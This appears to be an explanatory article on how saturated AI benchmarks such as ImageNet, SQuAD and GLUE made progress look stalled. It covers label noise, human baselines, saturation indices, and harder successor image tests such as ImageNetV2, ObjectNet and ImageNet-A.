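# When saturated benchmarks made AI progress look stalled: ImageNet, SQuAD, GLUE and their successors

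## What is benchmark saturation, and why can it look like a stall?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The items may be photographs to label, passages to answer questions about, or arithmetic problems to solve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the highest attainable mark that their scores no longer distinguish them. Record scores then level off, even if the systems keep improving. The best-known cases are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, around 2017, and SQuAD and GLUE, two tests of language understanding, in 2018 and 2019. In those years, some commentators wrote that the field had reached a plateau or was about to hit a wall.

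### Scores, baselines and ceilings

Results on a benchmark usually go onto a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score. Plotting the record scores by date gives the progress curve. Many benchmarks also come with a human baseline, the score of a particular group of people tested under particular conditions. Hurried crowd workers would set quite a different baseline from specialists given an afternoon to answer the same questions.

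The usable range of scores on a benchmark can be narrower than 0 to 100%. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) that random guessing scores 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers. A score of 100% may be impossible for any system because some of the reference answers are wrong or ambiguous, a problem researchers call label noise.

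Some of the faults are obvious. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed samples from fifteen older benchmarks. In one arithmetic problem, there are 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the answer marked correct is 2. Another problem has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. A system that reasons perfectly would be marked wrong on the first problem and would have to guess what the question writer meant on the second.

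*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated how many labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers judged each one, or a sample of them for the two largest test sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rate averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches), with ImageNet at about 6%. The average is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

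The ceiling of a benchmark is therefore the highest score attainable in practice, and headroom is the distance from the best current score to that ceiling or to the human baseline. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, the ceiling is only roughly 95%, because a system can agree with a wrong answer. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, presumably because the mistakes follow patterns that a large model can learn. A system may thus gain the last point or two on a noisy test by reproducing errors in the answer key.

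### Saturation and stagnation

People long used "saturated" loosely, both for tests on which machines had matched the human score and for tests on which scores had merely stopped moving. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, meaning the gaps between their scores are no larger than chance would produce on a test of that size, and those scores must be approaching the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated.

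Their definition describes a cluster of systems at one moment. Over time, scores stagnate when they stop rising while still well below the ceiling. Stagnation can end abruptly when somebody finds a better method, but scores on a saturated test are too close to the ceiling to jump in this way. The conference slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026) for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended abruptly.

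This definition doesn't use the human baseline, and Akhtar and colleagues warn against treating a human-level score as saturation. Suppose humans scored 80% on a test whose ceiling is 95%. Two systems scoring 84% and 91% would both beat the human baseline, but on a test of reasonable size their scores would still show clearly which is better. Akhtar and colleagues add that good human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, so a definition based on them would be unreliable anyway.

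To put a number on saturation, they compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the size of gap that chance could produce. Write s₁ and s₅ for those two scores as fractions and n for the number of test items. Then:

- SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n ), the estimated uncertainty in the gap
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, the gap measured in units of that uncertainty
- S = exp(−R²), the saturation index

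If the five leaders have identical scores, R is 0 and S is 1. As the leaders spread out, S falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of at least 0.7 "high" and at least 0.9 "very high".

For example, the five best recorded scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The formula gives an uncertainty of 3.4 points, so the one-point gap is only 0.3 times the uncertainty, and the index is 0.92. Of 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE and the second version of SQuAD, 29 had a high or very high index, and 14 of those were very high.

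The count of 29 depends heavily on how the formula treats test-set size. It uses the square root of n, the number of test questions, where an ordinary standard error uses n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this so that a few enormous test sets would not dominate the comparison. With plain n, the uncertainty for MATH-500 shrinks to 0.7 points and the index drops to 0.14, which is "low" on their scale, although a one-point gap would still fail a conventional significance test. When they made this substitution for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same band. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

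The other caution is that the formula doesn't include a ceiling. It uses the best observed score instead, so it tests only the first of the two conditions. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test of language models, gets an index of 0.99 even though its leaders score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe this as stagnation, and some of the other 28 may be stagnant too.

They also looked for traits associated with a high index. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions. Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula for the index includes test size, n.

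### One rise in skill, two tests

Invented numbers are the easiest way to see why a saturated test can suggest a stall. We can measure skill in log-odds, a scale with no upper limit. The odds of a right answer are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A system that gets half the questions right has log-odds of 0. Each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises the score to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, without ever reaching 100%. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds x back into a share of right answers.

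Suppose skill rises by one unit every year. The easy test has a ceiling of 95%, so the expected score is 0.95 times the logistic function of skill. The harder test has the same ceiling, but its questions are four units more difficult, so we subtract four from skill before applying the logistic function.

| Year | Skill | Easy test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 69.5% | 4.5% |
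| 2 | 2 | 83.7% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 90.5% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 93.3% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 94.4% | 69.5% |

The systems improve at the same pace throughout, but in the final year their scores rise by 1.1 points on the easy test and 22 on the harder one. Someone who followed only the easy test would think progress had been fast, then slowed and almost stopped, while someone who followed only the harder test would think it had been negligible for the first year or two and very fast afterwards.

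The S-shaped link between skill and score is a standard assumption. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted such a curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place models and tests on a common scale. They acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model can do, but the fit shows how narrow a range of skill one test can usefully measure. In their example, OpenAI's early GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while two much later models, o1 and o3, would both likely ace WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Neither test could be used to tell the models in its pair apart.

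The example assumed that skill rose steadily, but the easy test's scores alone can't show whether it did. If that test had a perfect answer key and a ceiling of 100%, the same scores, from 47.5% to 94.4%, would mean that skill grew by 0.92 units in the first year, then by 0.81, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.19. This severe slowdown would produce the same curve on the easy test as steady progress under a 95% ceiling. Scores on a harder test with an equally clean key would have risen by about 3 points in the last year, from 20.3% to 23.5%, compared with 22 points under steady progress.

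Even a reader who knows that the ceiling is 95% would find it hard to tell a complete halt from undiminished progress. If skill had stopped improving after year four, the score in year five would have stayed at 93.3%. With a full year of progress, it is 94.4%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the chance error in the difference between the two scores is also about 1.1 points, if they count as independent samples. Scores may also level off because researchers have lost interest in the test and stopped trying to beat it, a possibility Ott and colleagues list alongside technical stagnation and a reached ceiling.

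### What log-odds can and cannot repair

Some of the flattening comes from the percentage scale, and comparing error rates as ratios removes it. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes, and so does going from 98% to 99%, but the first looks like five times as much progress. In the example, if the answer key has no errors, accuracy on the easy test rises from 98.2% to 99.3% in the fifth year. That is only 1.1 points, but the error rate falls from 1.8% to 0.67%, a factor of 2.7, and the log-odds rise by exactly one unit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a similar point about the computing power spent on a model. As computing power grows, accuracy on a fixed benchmark converges towards 100%, while the logarithm of one over the error rate keeps rising in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of computing power.

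Near the top, though, these measures depend on a handful of questions. A perfect score makes the log-odds infinite, so *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants anticipate what a user needs, adds half an answer to both the right and the wrong count before taking the logarithm. With that correction, 500 right answers out of 500 give log-odds of 6.9 and 499 give 5.8, so one question changes the log-odds by more than a year of progress does in the example.

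Label noise is a worse problem. Under the 95% ceiling, the error rate on the easy test falls from 6.7% to 5.6% in the final year, because five percentage points of each rate come from mistakes in the answer key, which greater skill can't remove. The error ratio is only 1.2, and the log-odds rise by 0.19 while skill rises by 1, so both measures show a slowdown that did not happen.

In principle, one can correct for this by dividing the scores by the ceiling before taking log-odds. Using the correct ceiling of 95% gives the true gain of one unit, but an estimate of 96% gives half a unit, and 94.5% gives 2.2. An error of a point or less can therefore make steady progress look like a slump or a boom, and few benchmarks have a ceiling known to within a point.

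A ceiling estimated from the score curve can be wrong. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to the record scores on several tests and estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Those fits used seven and eight data points, respectively. The same method gave a ceiling of 104% for HumanEval, a programming test, even though the maximum score is 100%.

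Repairing the answer key is slower but works better. Vendrow and colleagues gave the questions from their fifteen benchmarks to several leading models, inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the key or removed the question where they found a fault. On eight of the fourteen benchmarks where they could make the comparison, faults in the test had caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. The genuine errors that remained showed differences between the models again. On the 273 remaining questions, o1 made no errors and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash made 13.

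## How close to its ceiling was ImageNet in 2017?

Given five guesses per photograph, the winner of the 2017 ImageNet contest included the right label for 97.75% of the test photographs, and many people concluded that the benchmark was more or less solved. With a single guess, the best systems of that year were right a little over 82% of the time, which left much more room for improvement.

### The contest and its scores

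ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. The contest built on it, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 of its categories. From 2012 the categories included 120 breeds of dog and the images stayed the same. Teams trained their systems on 1.2 million photographs and could check them on a validation set of another 50,000. The organisers scored the entries on 100,000 test photographs whose labels they kept secret.

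Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how ImageNet's photographs were labelled. The organisers collected photographs by searching for each category's name on image search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to decide whether each photograph contained the object. At least ten workers voted on an initial sample from each category, and the organisers used those votes to set how much agreement the remaining photographs needed, with "Burmese cat" requiring more votes than "cat".

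Each photograph's label came from the search that found it, and nobody asked the workers which of the 1,000 categories fitted it best. If a search for strawberries turned up a picture of a strawberry next to an apple, the label was "strawberry", and a system that answered "apple" was marked wrong. Labelling every object in every photograph would have cost too much, so the organisers allowed each system five guesses instead. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

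At first the organisers also calculated top-1 error and a score that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. Allowing five guesses protects a system from ambiguous labels, but it also lets a system that can't tell five similar terriers apart list all five and get full credit.

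The table gives the winning top-5 error for each year, counting only systems trained on the data the organisers provided. The figures for 2010, 2016 and 2017 come from the results ImageNet published after each contest. The others come from a chart by the 2015 winners, He, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deep Residual Learning* (2015). All eight match the rounded figures that the organisers Park, Liu and colleagues presented at the end of the contest's run in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (2017).

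| Year | Winning top-5 error | Reduction from the previous year's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% |

AlexNet, the first deep neural network to win, cut the winning error by 9.4 percentage points in 2012. (A version trained on extra photographs had an even lower error of 15.3%, according to ImageNet (2012).) The winning error fell by only 0.6 points in 2016 and 0.7 in 2017. These declines look larger as a percentage of the previous year's error, but they were still smaller than those of 2014 and 2015. Faulty labels may explain some of the slowdown. If one percentage point of error had been impossible to remove, the remaining error would have fallen by 55% in 2015, 23% in 2016 and 37% in 2017, so 2016 would still look slow.

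Another possible reason is that fewer people were trying. Park and colleagues counted 172 entries across all the contest's tasks in 2016 and 115 in 2017.

The test was still large enough to distinguish the leading systems. In 2017 the winning team, WMW, missed 2,251 photographs and the runner-up missed 2,481. The difference is 0.23 percentage points, more than three times the chance error of about 0.07 points. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is 0.58 for the best entries of the top five teams, which is below "high". With an ordinary standard error, the index would be practically zero. ImageNet was therefore close to its top-5 ceiling in 2017 but not yet saturated by their definition.

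### Was it 29 of 38 teams?

In ImageNet's complete 2017 results for classification with the provided training data, 29 of the 38 entries had an error below 5%. A team could submit several entries, and these 38 came from only 11 teams. WMW alone accounted for five of the 29. The often repeated statistic that 29 of 38 teams scored above 95% therefore counts entries as teams. Park and colleagues' slides can't be used to confirm it, since they list only the four leading teams for classification.

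The other count that people cite, 27 teams, matches the number of different team names across all the tasks, including object detection in photographs and video. Many of these teams never entered the classification task.

Nine of the 11 teams had a best entry above 95% accuracy. That is a slightly larger share than 29 of 38, so the mistake exaggerates the number of teams above 95% but not the proportion. The entries below 95% are also weak evidence of how hard the photographs were. Four of them had error rates above 99.6%, about what five random guesses would give, presumably because the teams had submitted faulty files.

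### The human score of 5.1%

The winning error dropped below 5.1% in 2015, and 5.1% was the figure people usually quoted for humans. It came from one person.

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The annotator picked five categories. Untrained people found this extremely difficult, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the comparison relied on two annotators who had practised. The first practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 with an error of 5.1%. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. They averaged about one photograph a minute, though some animals took several minutes.

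The annotators were compared with GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, which had an error of 6.8% on the first annotator's 1,500 photographs. The first annotator beat it by 1.7 points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). The second annotator did far worse than GoogLeNet, which had an error of 5.8% on that annotator's smaller sample. If the organisers had published only the second annotator's score, machines would have passed "human level" by 2014, and arguably in 2013, when the winning error was 11.7%.

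Two people are too few to show how well humans do in general, and these two had error rates that differed by much more than those of the machines compared with them. Both people labelled the same 204 photographs, and they were both wrong on only 2.4% of them, which is close to the winning error rate of 2017. The comparison with a single system isn't fair, because the two people had up to ten guesses between them and the 204 photographs were easier than average for GoogLeNet. But the result does suggest that many of the human errors were avoidable.

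About two thirds of the first annotator's 76 errors came from unfamiliarity with the categories. The annotator confused similar breeds or species in 28 cases, didn't realise that the right category was on the list in 18, and had seen too few example pictures in four. GoogLeNet had learned the categories from more than a million photographs and rarely failed in this way. It had trouble with very small or thin objects, photographs altered with colour filters, and drawings, toys and statues. None of the annotator's errors happened because an object was small or thin, or because a picture was abstract.

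"Above human level" thus meant that a system's five guesses included the expected label more often than those of one practised annotator. A system could achieve this by being much better at dog breeds while remaining worse than almost anyone at recognising a sketch, so the result was not evidence that machines saw as well as people do. The annotator's 5.1% error rate was not a ceiling either, as the winning error later fell to less than half that rate.

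### Why the contest ended

The last contest closed with a workshop on 26 July 2017. Fei-Fei Li, who started ImageNet, and Jia Deng, who built it with her, announced there that the contest would move to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. In *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng explained the move by saying that "democratizing data is vital to democratizing AI". They pointed to a tenfold reduction in classification error since 2010 but did not say that the test left no room for improvement.

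Classification was already no longer the central task. The main competitions that ImageNet (2015) announced were object detection and object localization, in which a system has to name an object and draw a box around it. The organisers still calculated classification error for the localization entries, which produced the 2.25% figure. WMW supplied no boxes, so its localization error was 59%. The three contests that ImageNet (2017) handed to Kaggle were localization, detection and detection in video.

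Li and Deng wanted the field to move from recognising objects to understanding scenes. One of their examples was a photograph of a man weighing himself while another man secretly presses a foot on the scale and people nearby laugh. A good classifier could find the people and the scale, but to understand the picture, a system would have to work out that the extra foot raises the reading, that the man on the scale doesn't know, and that this is a prank. To support this work, they presented Visual Genome, a set of 108,249 images with 1.5 million labelled relationships between objects and 1.8 million questions and answers.

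### Object detection in the same year

Systems were also far from mastering much simpler tasks than understanding a prank. In the detection task, a system had to find every instance of 200 kinds of object in a photograph and draw a box around each one. For most objects, a box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. Missed objects, false alarms and duplicate boxes all lowered the score.

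Each box came with a confidence value. Accepting boxes with lower confidence finds more objects but also produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under a curve that plots the share of boxes that are correct against the share of objects found. The contest's score was the mean average precision over the 200 categories.

Park and colleagues give the best scores as 23% in 2013, 44% in 2014, 62% in 2015, 66% in 2016 and 73% in 2017. The 2017 winner, BDAT, was more than seven points ahead of the next team. Scores also rose more in 2017 than in 2016, even though top-5 classification error had little room left to fall. The organisers replaced some of the test photographs in 2017, so the comparison between years isn't exact.

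A detection score of 73% doesn't mean a system found 73% of the objects, and it can't be compared directly with the 97.75% for classification. Nobody had measured a human baseline for detection, so its exact ceiling is unknown. But a gain of about seven points in a single year shows there had been at least that much headroom in 2016. Someone following detection in 2017 would have had little reason to think computer vision was stalling.

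### What the remaining errors were

The room left for improvement in classification depended on how many of the remaining errors were the systems' fault. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five with a wrong label, or 0.3%. Northcutt and colleagues later used a different method and estimated that about 6% of the validation set was mislabeled. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but the winning score of 2017 shows that the higher one doesn't limit top-5 accuracy to 94%. If 6% of the test labels were wrong too, WMW's five guesses must have included the wrong label in most of those cases, which is quite possible when that label names a similar breed or another object in the picture.

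Allowing only one guess gives much less protection against flawed labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the validation set. A range of image models proposed labels and human raters judged which ones applied, so one photograph could have several correct answers. The original label was among the correct answers for only about 90% of the photographs. The first guesses of the best 2020 models were correct slightly more often than the original labels. Recent improvements were also smaller when measured with the new labels, so some of the apparent progress on the old ones probably came from learning patterns specific to the original labelling process.

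Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the human comparison more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Over about a year, five trained people first worked out all the acceptable labels for 40,000 photographs, from ImageNet and from a newer test set made in the same way. They then took the test themselves, making one guess per photograph, which counted as correct if it matched any acceptable label. Only the newest models, from 2020, equalled the best of the five. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, people were still about four points ahead of the best model on the ImageNet photographs. This suggests that the claim that machines had overtaken humans in 2015 was about five years early, if "humans" means well-trained people given one guess.

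Both studies leave open what the last few mistakes were like. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had experts review every remaining mistake that a few top models made on photographs with several acceptable labels. The best models by then scored above 97% on these photographs. Nearly half of the mistakes were correct answers missing even from the improved labels, while about 40% were plainly wrong to a human reviewer. The reviewers made a small test from 68 of the worst cases, on the grounds that a good model should get almost all of them right. Nobody could have told from the score how many of the errors were real failures rather than faulty grading.

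### How much room was left

After 2017, no advance in image recognition, however large, could have raised the top-5 score by more than 2.25 points. The hand check by Russakovsky and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of that was attainable. If the wrong labels they found were the only unavoidable errors, 1.9 points were left. They also attributed 24 of GoogLeNet's 102 errors to photographs crowded with objects from many categories, often more than five, with little to indicate which one the label referred to. If no system could do better than GoogLeNet on those, another 1.6 points were unattainable, leaving 0.3. The true figure is probably in between, since a better system can sometimes guess which object the label refers to.

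Top-1 accuracy had several times as much room to improve as top-5. According to 1Cademy's *ImageNet Classification Results and Benchmarks*, a set of study notes, the best single network from the 2015 winners had a top-5 error of 4.5% on the validation set but a top-1 error of 19.4%. In 2017 NASNet, a network that Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues at Google designed partly by automated search, brought top-1 error below 18%. If the original labels were acceptable for about 90% of the photographs, a perfect system that didn't imitate the labelling mistakes would have scored at most about 90%, roughly eight points above the best 2017 result. Models had passed 90% by 2022, so the practical ceiling was a little higher.

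## What did harder image tests show about progress after 2017?

The record for top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 83% in 2017 to 91% by 2022, which cut the error rate nearly in half.

### One guess per photograph

The biggest steps came from training on far more pictures than the contest supplied. In 2018 Facebook trained a network to predict the hashtags on nearly a billion Instagram photographs, then adapted it to ImageNet's categories. It scored 85.4%. In 2019 Google trained a network on ImageNet, used it to label 300 million more pictures, trained a larger network on both sets, and repeated the cycle. This method, called Noisy Student, reached 88.4%.

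Late in 2020, Google applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to photographs. Its vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and handles them much as a language model handles the words of a sentence. It scored 88.6%, hardly more than Noisy Student, but took less computing to train. A version with nearly two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) passed 90% in 2021, after training on about three billion pictures. CoCa, another Google network, reached 91.0% in 2022 after learning from labelled pictures and from pictures paired with text from the web.

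The models that set these records differed from earlier ones in data, size and design all at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. In 2020, Facebook trained DeiT, a vision transformer, on only the contest's 1.2 million photographs. Its base version scored about 82%, no better than NASNet in 2017, so the transformer design alone probably contributed little to the records.

Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of continuous growth, and they found new records in image classification well into 2021. They also mention that the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, described gains in computer vision as flattening that year. Both descriptions are defensible, because accuracy kept rising but more slowly. When Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested older networks for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, AlexNet from 2012 scored 56.5%, ResNet-152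 from 2015 scored 78.3% and NASNet scored 82.5%. Top-1 accuracy rose by about seven points a year from 2012 to 2015, and by less than two a year from 2017 to 2022.

Log-odds don't show whether that was a real slowdown, because the result depends on the highest accuracy ImageNet's labels allow. If the labels were perfect, the yearly gain would have fallen from 0.34 units before 2015 to 0.15 after 2017. If wrong and ambiguous labels limited accuracy to 92%, the yearly gain would have risen slightly, from 0.43 to 0.47. Nobody knows the limit precisely enough to choose between these two cases, so finding out requires testing models on other photographs.

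### ImageNetV2: new photographs, old procedure

By 2019 researchers had been comparing network designs on the same validation photographs for almost a decade. Some of the recent gains might have come from fitting those photographs, in which case the networks would have been improving even less than their scores suggested.

Recht and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's, and again had at least ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each one. They mixed in photographs from the old validation set to measure how often workers selected those too. For each of the 1,000 categories, they then drew ten new photographs with selection rates similar to those of the old ones, and removed wrong labels by hand.

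All the networks tested did worse on the new photographs. Top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet and from 82.9% to 72.2% for PNASNet, the best network of 2018. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, between the scores of the 2013 and 2014 contest winners.

If fitting the old test had caused these drops, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. They lost slightly less than the old ones. Across all the networks, a straight line describes the relation well:

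new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A gain of one point on the old test therefore went with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't detect whether tuning inflated all the scores by a similar amount, but such inflation would not affect the size of the gains.

It would be easy to read too much into a slope above 1. In log-odds, the step from AlexNet to PNASNet was 1.32 units on the old test and 1.20 on the new one, so about nine tenths of the gain carried over. The slope exceeds 1 because scores on the harder test are less compressed near the top. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Give each network a skill s, and suppose the difficulties of the photographs in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected accuracy is then

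Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Raising μ lowers every score but keeps the networks in order.

The reason the new photographs were harder is less clear. The team assembled two easier versions from the same pool of candidates. In one, workers had selected the average photograph 93% of the time, and networks scored about two points higher than on the original ImageNet. In the main version, the figure was 73%, and networks scored about twelve points lower. All the labels were correct as far as the team could tell, so the choice of photographs alone moved the scores by 14 points, which is about the full range of scores among AlexNet's successors.

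The matching of selection rates may have been biased. Ten votes give only a rough measure of how clear a photograph is. A new Flickr picture that scored well is more likely to have done so by chance than one that had already passed ImageNet's own check, so the new set probably contained more unclear pictures than intended. A reanalysis by Engstrom and colleagues, cited in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), puts the true drop below 3.6 points.

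This dispute is about the size of the drop and doesn't undermine the gains. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 5.2 points in the two years between ResNet-152 and NASNet, while the contest's winning top-5 score rose by 1.3. The late improvements were real, and top-5 scoring made them look smaller than they were. But progress did slow, from nearly eight points a year on ImageNetV2 in the three years between AlexNet and ResNet-152 (23 points in total) to fewer than three a year afterwards. A ceiling can't explain the slowdown, because scores on this test were still well below the maximum.

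### ObjectNet: household objects in unusual positions

Online photographs of chairs usually show them upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. A network can exploit these regularities, for example by using a kitchen background as a hint that the object is a kettle. Such shortcuts let it answer correctly without recognizing the object. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) commissioned new photographs for *ObjectNet* to try to remove these hints.

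To build ObjectNet, researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app assigned each worker an object and randomly chose one of four kinds of room, a rotation and a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at an angle). It showed the rotation with an animated box instead of an example photograph, so that workers wouldn't look for objects resembling the example. Nearly 6,000 workers submitted 95,824 pictures, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. About 23% of the submissions were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object.

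The team tested six networks, from AlexNet to PNASNet, on the 113 of these categories that are also in ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. ResNet-152 named the object correctly in 29% of the pictures. Its accuracy was 60 to 80% for plungers, safety pins and drills, but less than 5% for plates, pitchers and French presses. In a preliminary check, seven people scored around 95%, though they had the slightly different task of saying which objects were in the scene.

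The randomised conditions accounted for much of the difficulty. ResNet-152's accuracy varied by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms for an object, by 20 points between rotations and by 15 between viewpoints. Most of the loss disappeared when the team counted only the favourable conditions. Extra training helped less than it usually does. The network reached 45% accuracy after seeing 16 ObjectNet pictures per category and 50% after seeing 64.

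Two papers criticize this result. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objects that Barbu and colleagues tested the networks on whole scenes containing several objects, though the networks had learned from pictures of single objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeats the objection and covers the 18,574 pictures in the shared categories, with a box around each target object. Part of the drop therefore reflects clutter, since a network that correctly names the table under the teapot gets no credit. Cropping the pictures recovers some of the loss, but a large gap remains.

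ObjectNet scores rose after AlexNet appeared in 2012, although Barbu and colleagues wrote that "since AlexNet no detector has shown a large performance jump". The gap between ObjectNet and ImageNet scores stayed between 40 and 45 points while ImageNet scores climbed steeply, so ObjectNet scores must have climbed by nearly as much. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used 204 networks to examine a separate question, whether networks were becoming any less sensitive to a change of photographs.

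### ImageNet-A: photographs that fooled a standard network

Hendrycks and colleagues made their test hard by selecting photographs that existing models misclassified. They chose 200 ImageNet categories that should be easy to tell apart, leaving out pairs such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, and downloaded many photographs from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Then they ran two versions of ResNet-50, a smaller model in the same family as ResNet-152, on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded the photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence.

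The ImageNet-A team kept at most 15 examples of each mistake, such as confusing a lynx with a Persian cat, so that no common mistake would dominate the test. They then hand-picked clear photographs with only one plausible label. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the network filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated mistakes, and 80 went into the test. The finished set has 7,500 photographs. The team estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%, and ordinary networks score at least that on normal ImageNet pictures of the same categories.

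A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A. Many errors came from the background or texture. Networks tended to label an image "hummingbird" if it contained a hummingbird feeder, and "shovel" if it contained snow. The label for one swimming alligator changed between "cliff," "lynx" and "fox squirrel," depending on the frame.

The usual remedies did little to raise ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A. The best of several ways of altering the training pictures raised it to 7.3%, and training first on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million photographs raised it to 11.4%. Training the network further on four fifths of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve its score on the remaining fifth. Changing the network's structure worked better. Res2Net-152, a redesign of ResNet-152 that handles detail at several scales, scored 22.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better designs were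 the promising route.

### Old and new networks on the same tests

The table compares networks from 2012 to 2017 with later ones. For the older networks, Recht and colleagues measured the ImageNet and ImageNetV2 scores, Barbu and colleagues the ObjectNet score, and Hendrycks and colleagues the ImageNet-A scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also measured DeiT's ImageNet-A score. The other figures are published results for the later networks. All scores are based on one guess per image, and a dash marks a missing figure.

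| Network | Year | Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.2 million | 56.5% | 44.0% | – | 1.8% |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 1.2 million | 74.2% | 61.9% | – | 3.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 1.2 million | 78.3% | 67.0% | 29% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 2017 | 1.2 million | – | – | – | 9.4% |
| NASNet | 2017 | 1.2 million | 82.5% | 72.2% | – | – |
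| Facebook's Instagram network | 2018 | nearly 1 billion | 85.4% | – | – | 61.0% |
| Noisy Student | 2019 | 300 million | 88.4% | – | – | 83.7% |
| DeiT-base | 2020 | 1.2 million | 82% | – | – | 28.2% |
| CLIP | 2021 | 400 million | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
| CoCa | 2022 | billions | 86.3% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 90.2% |

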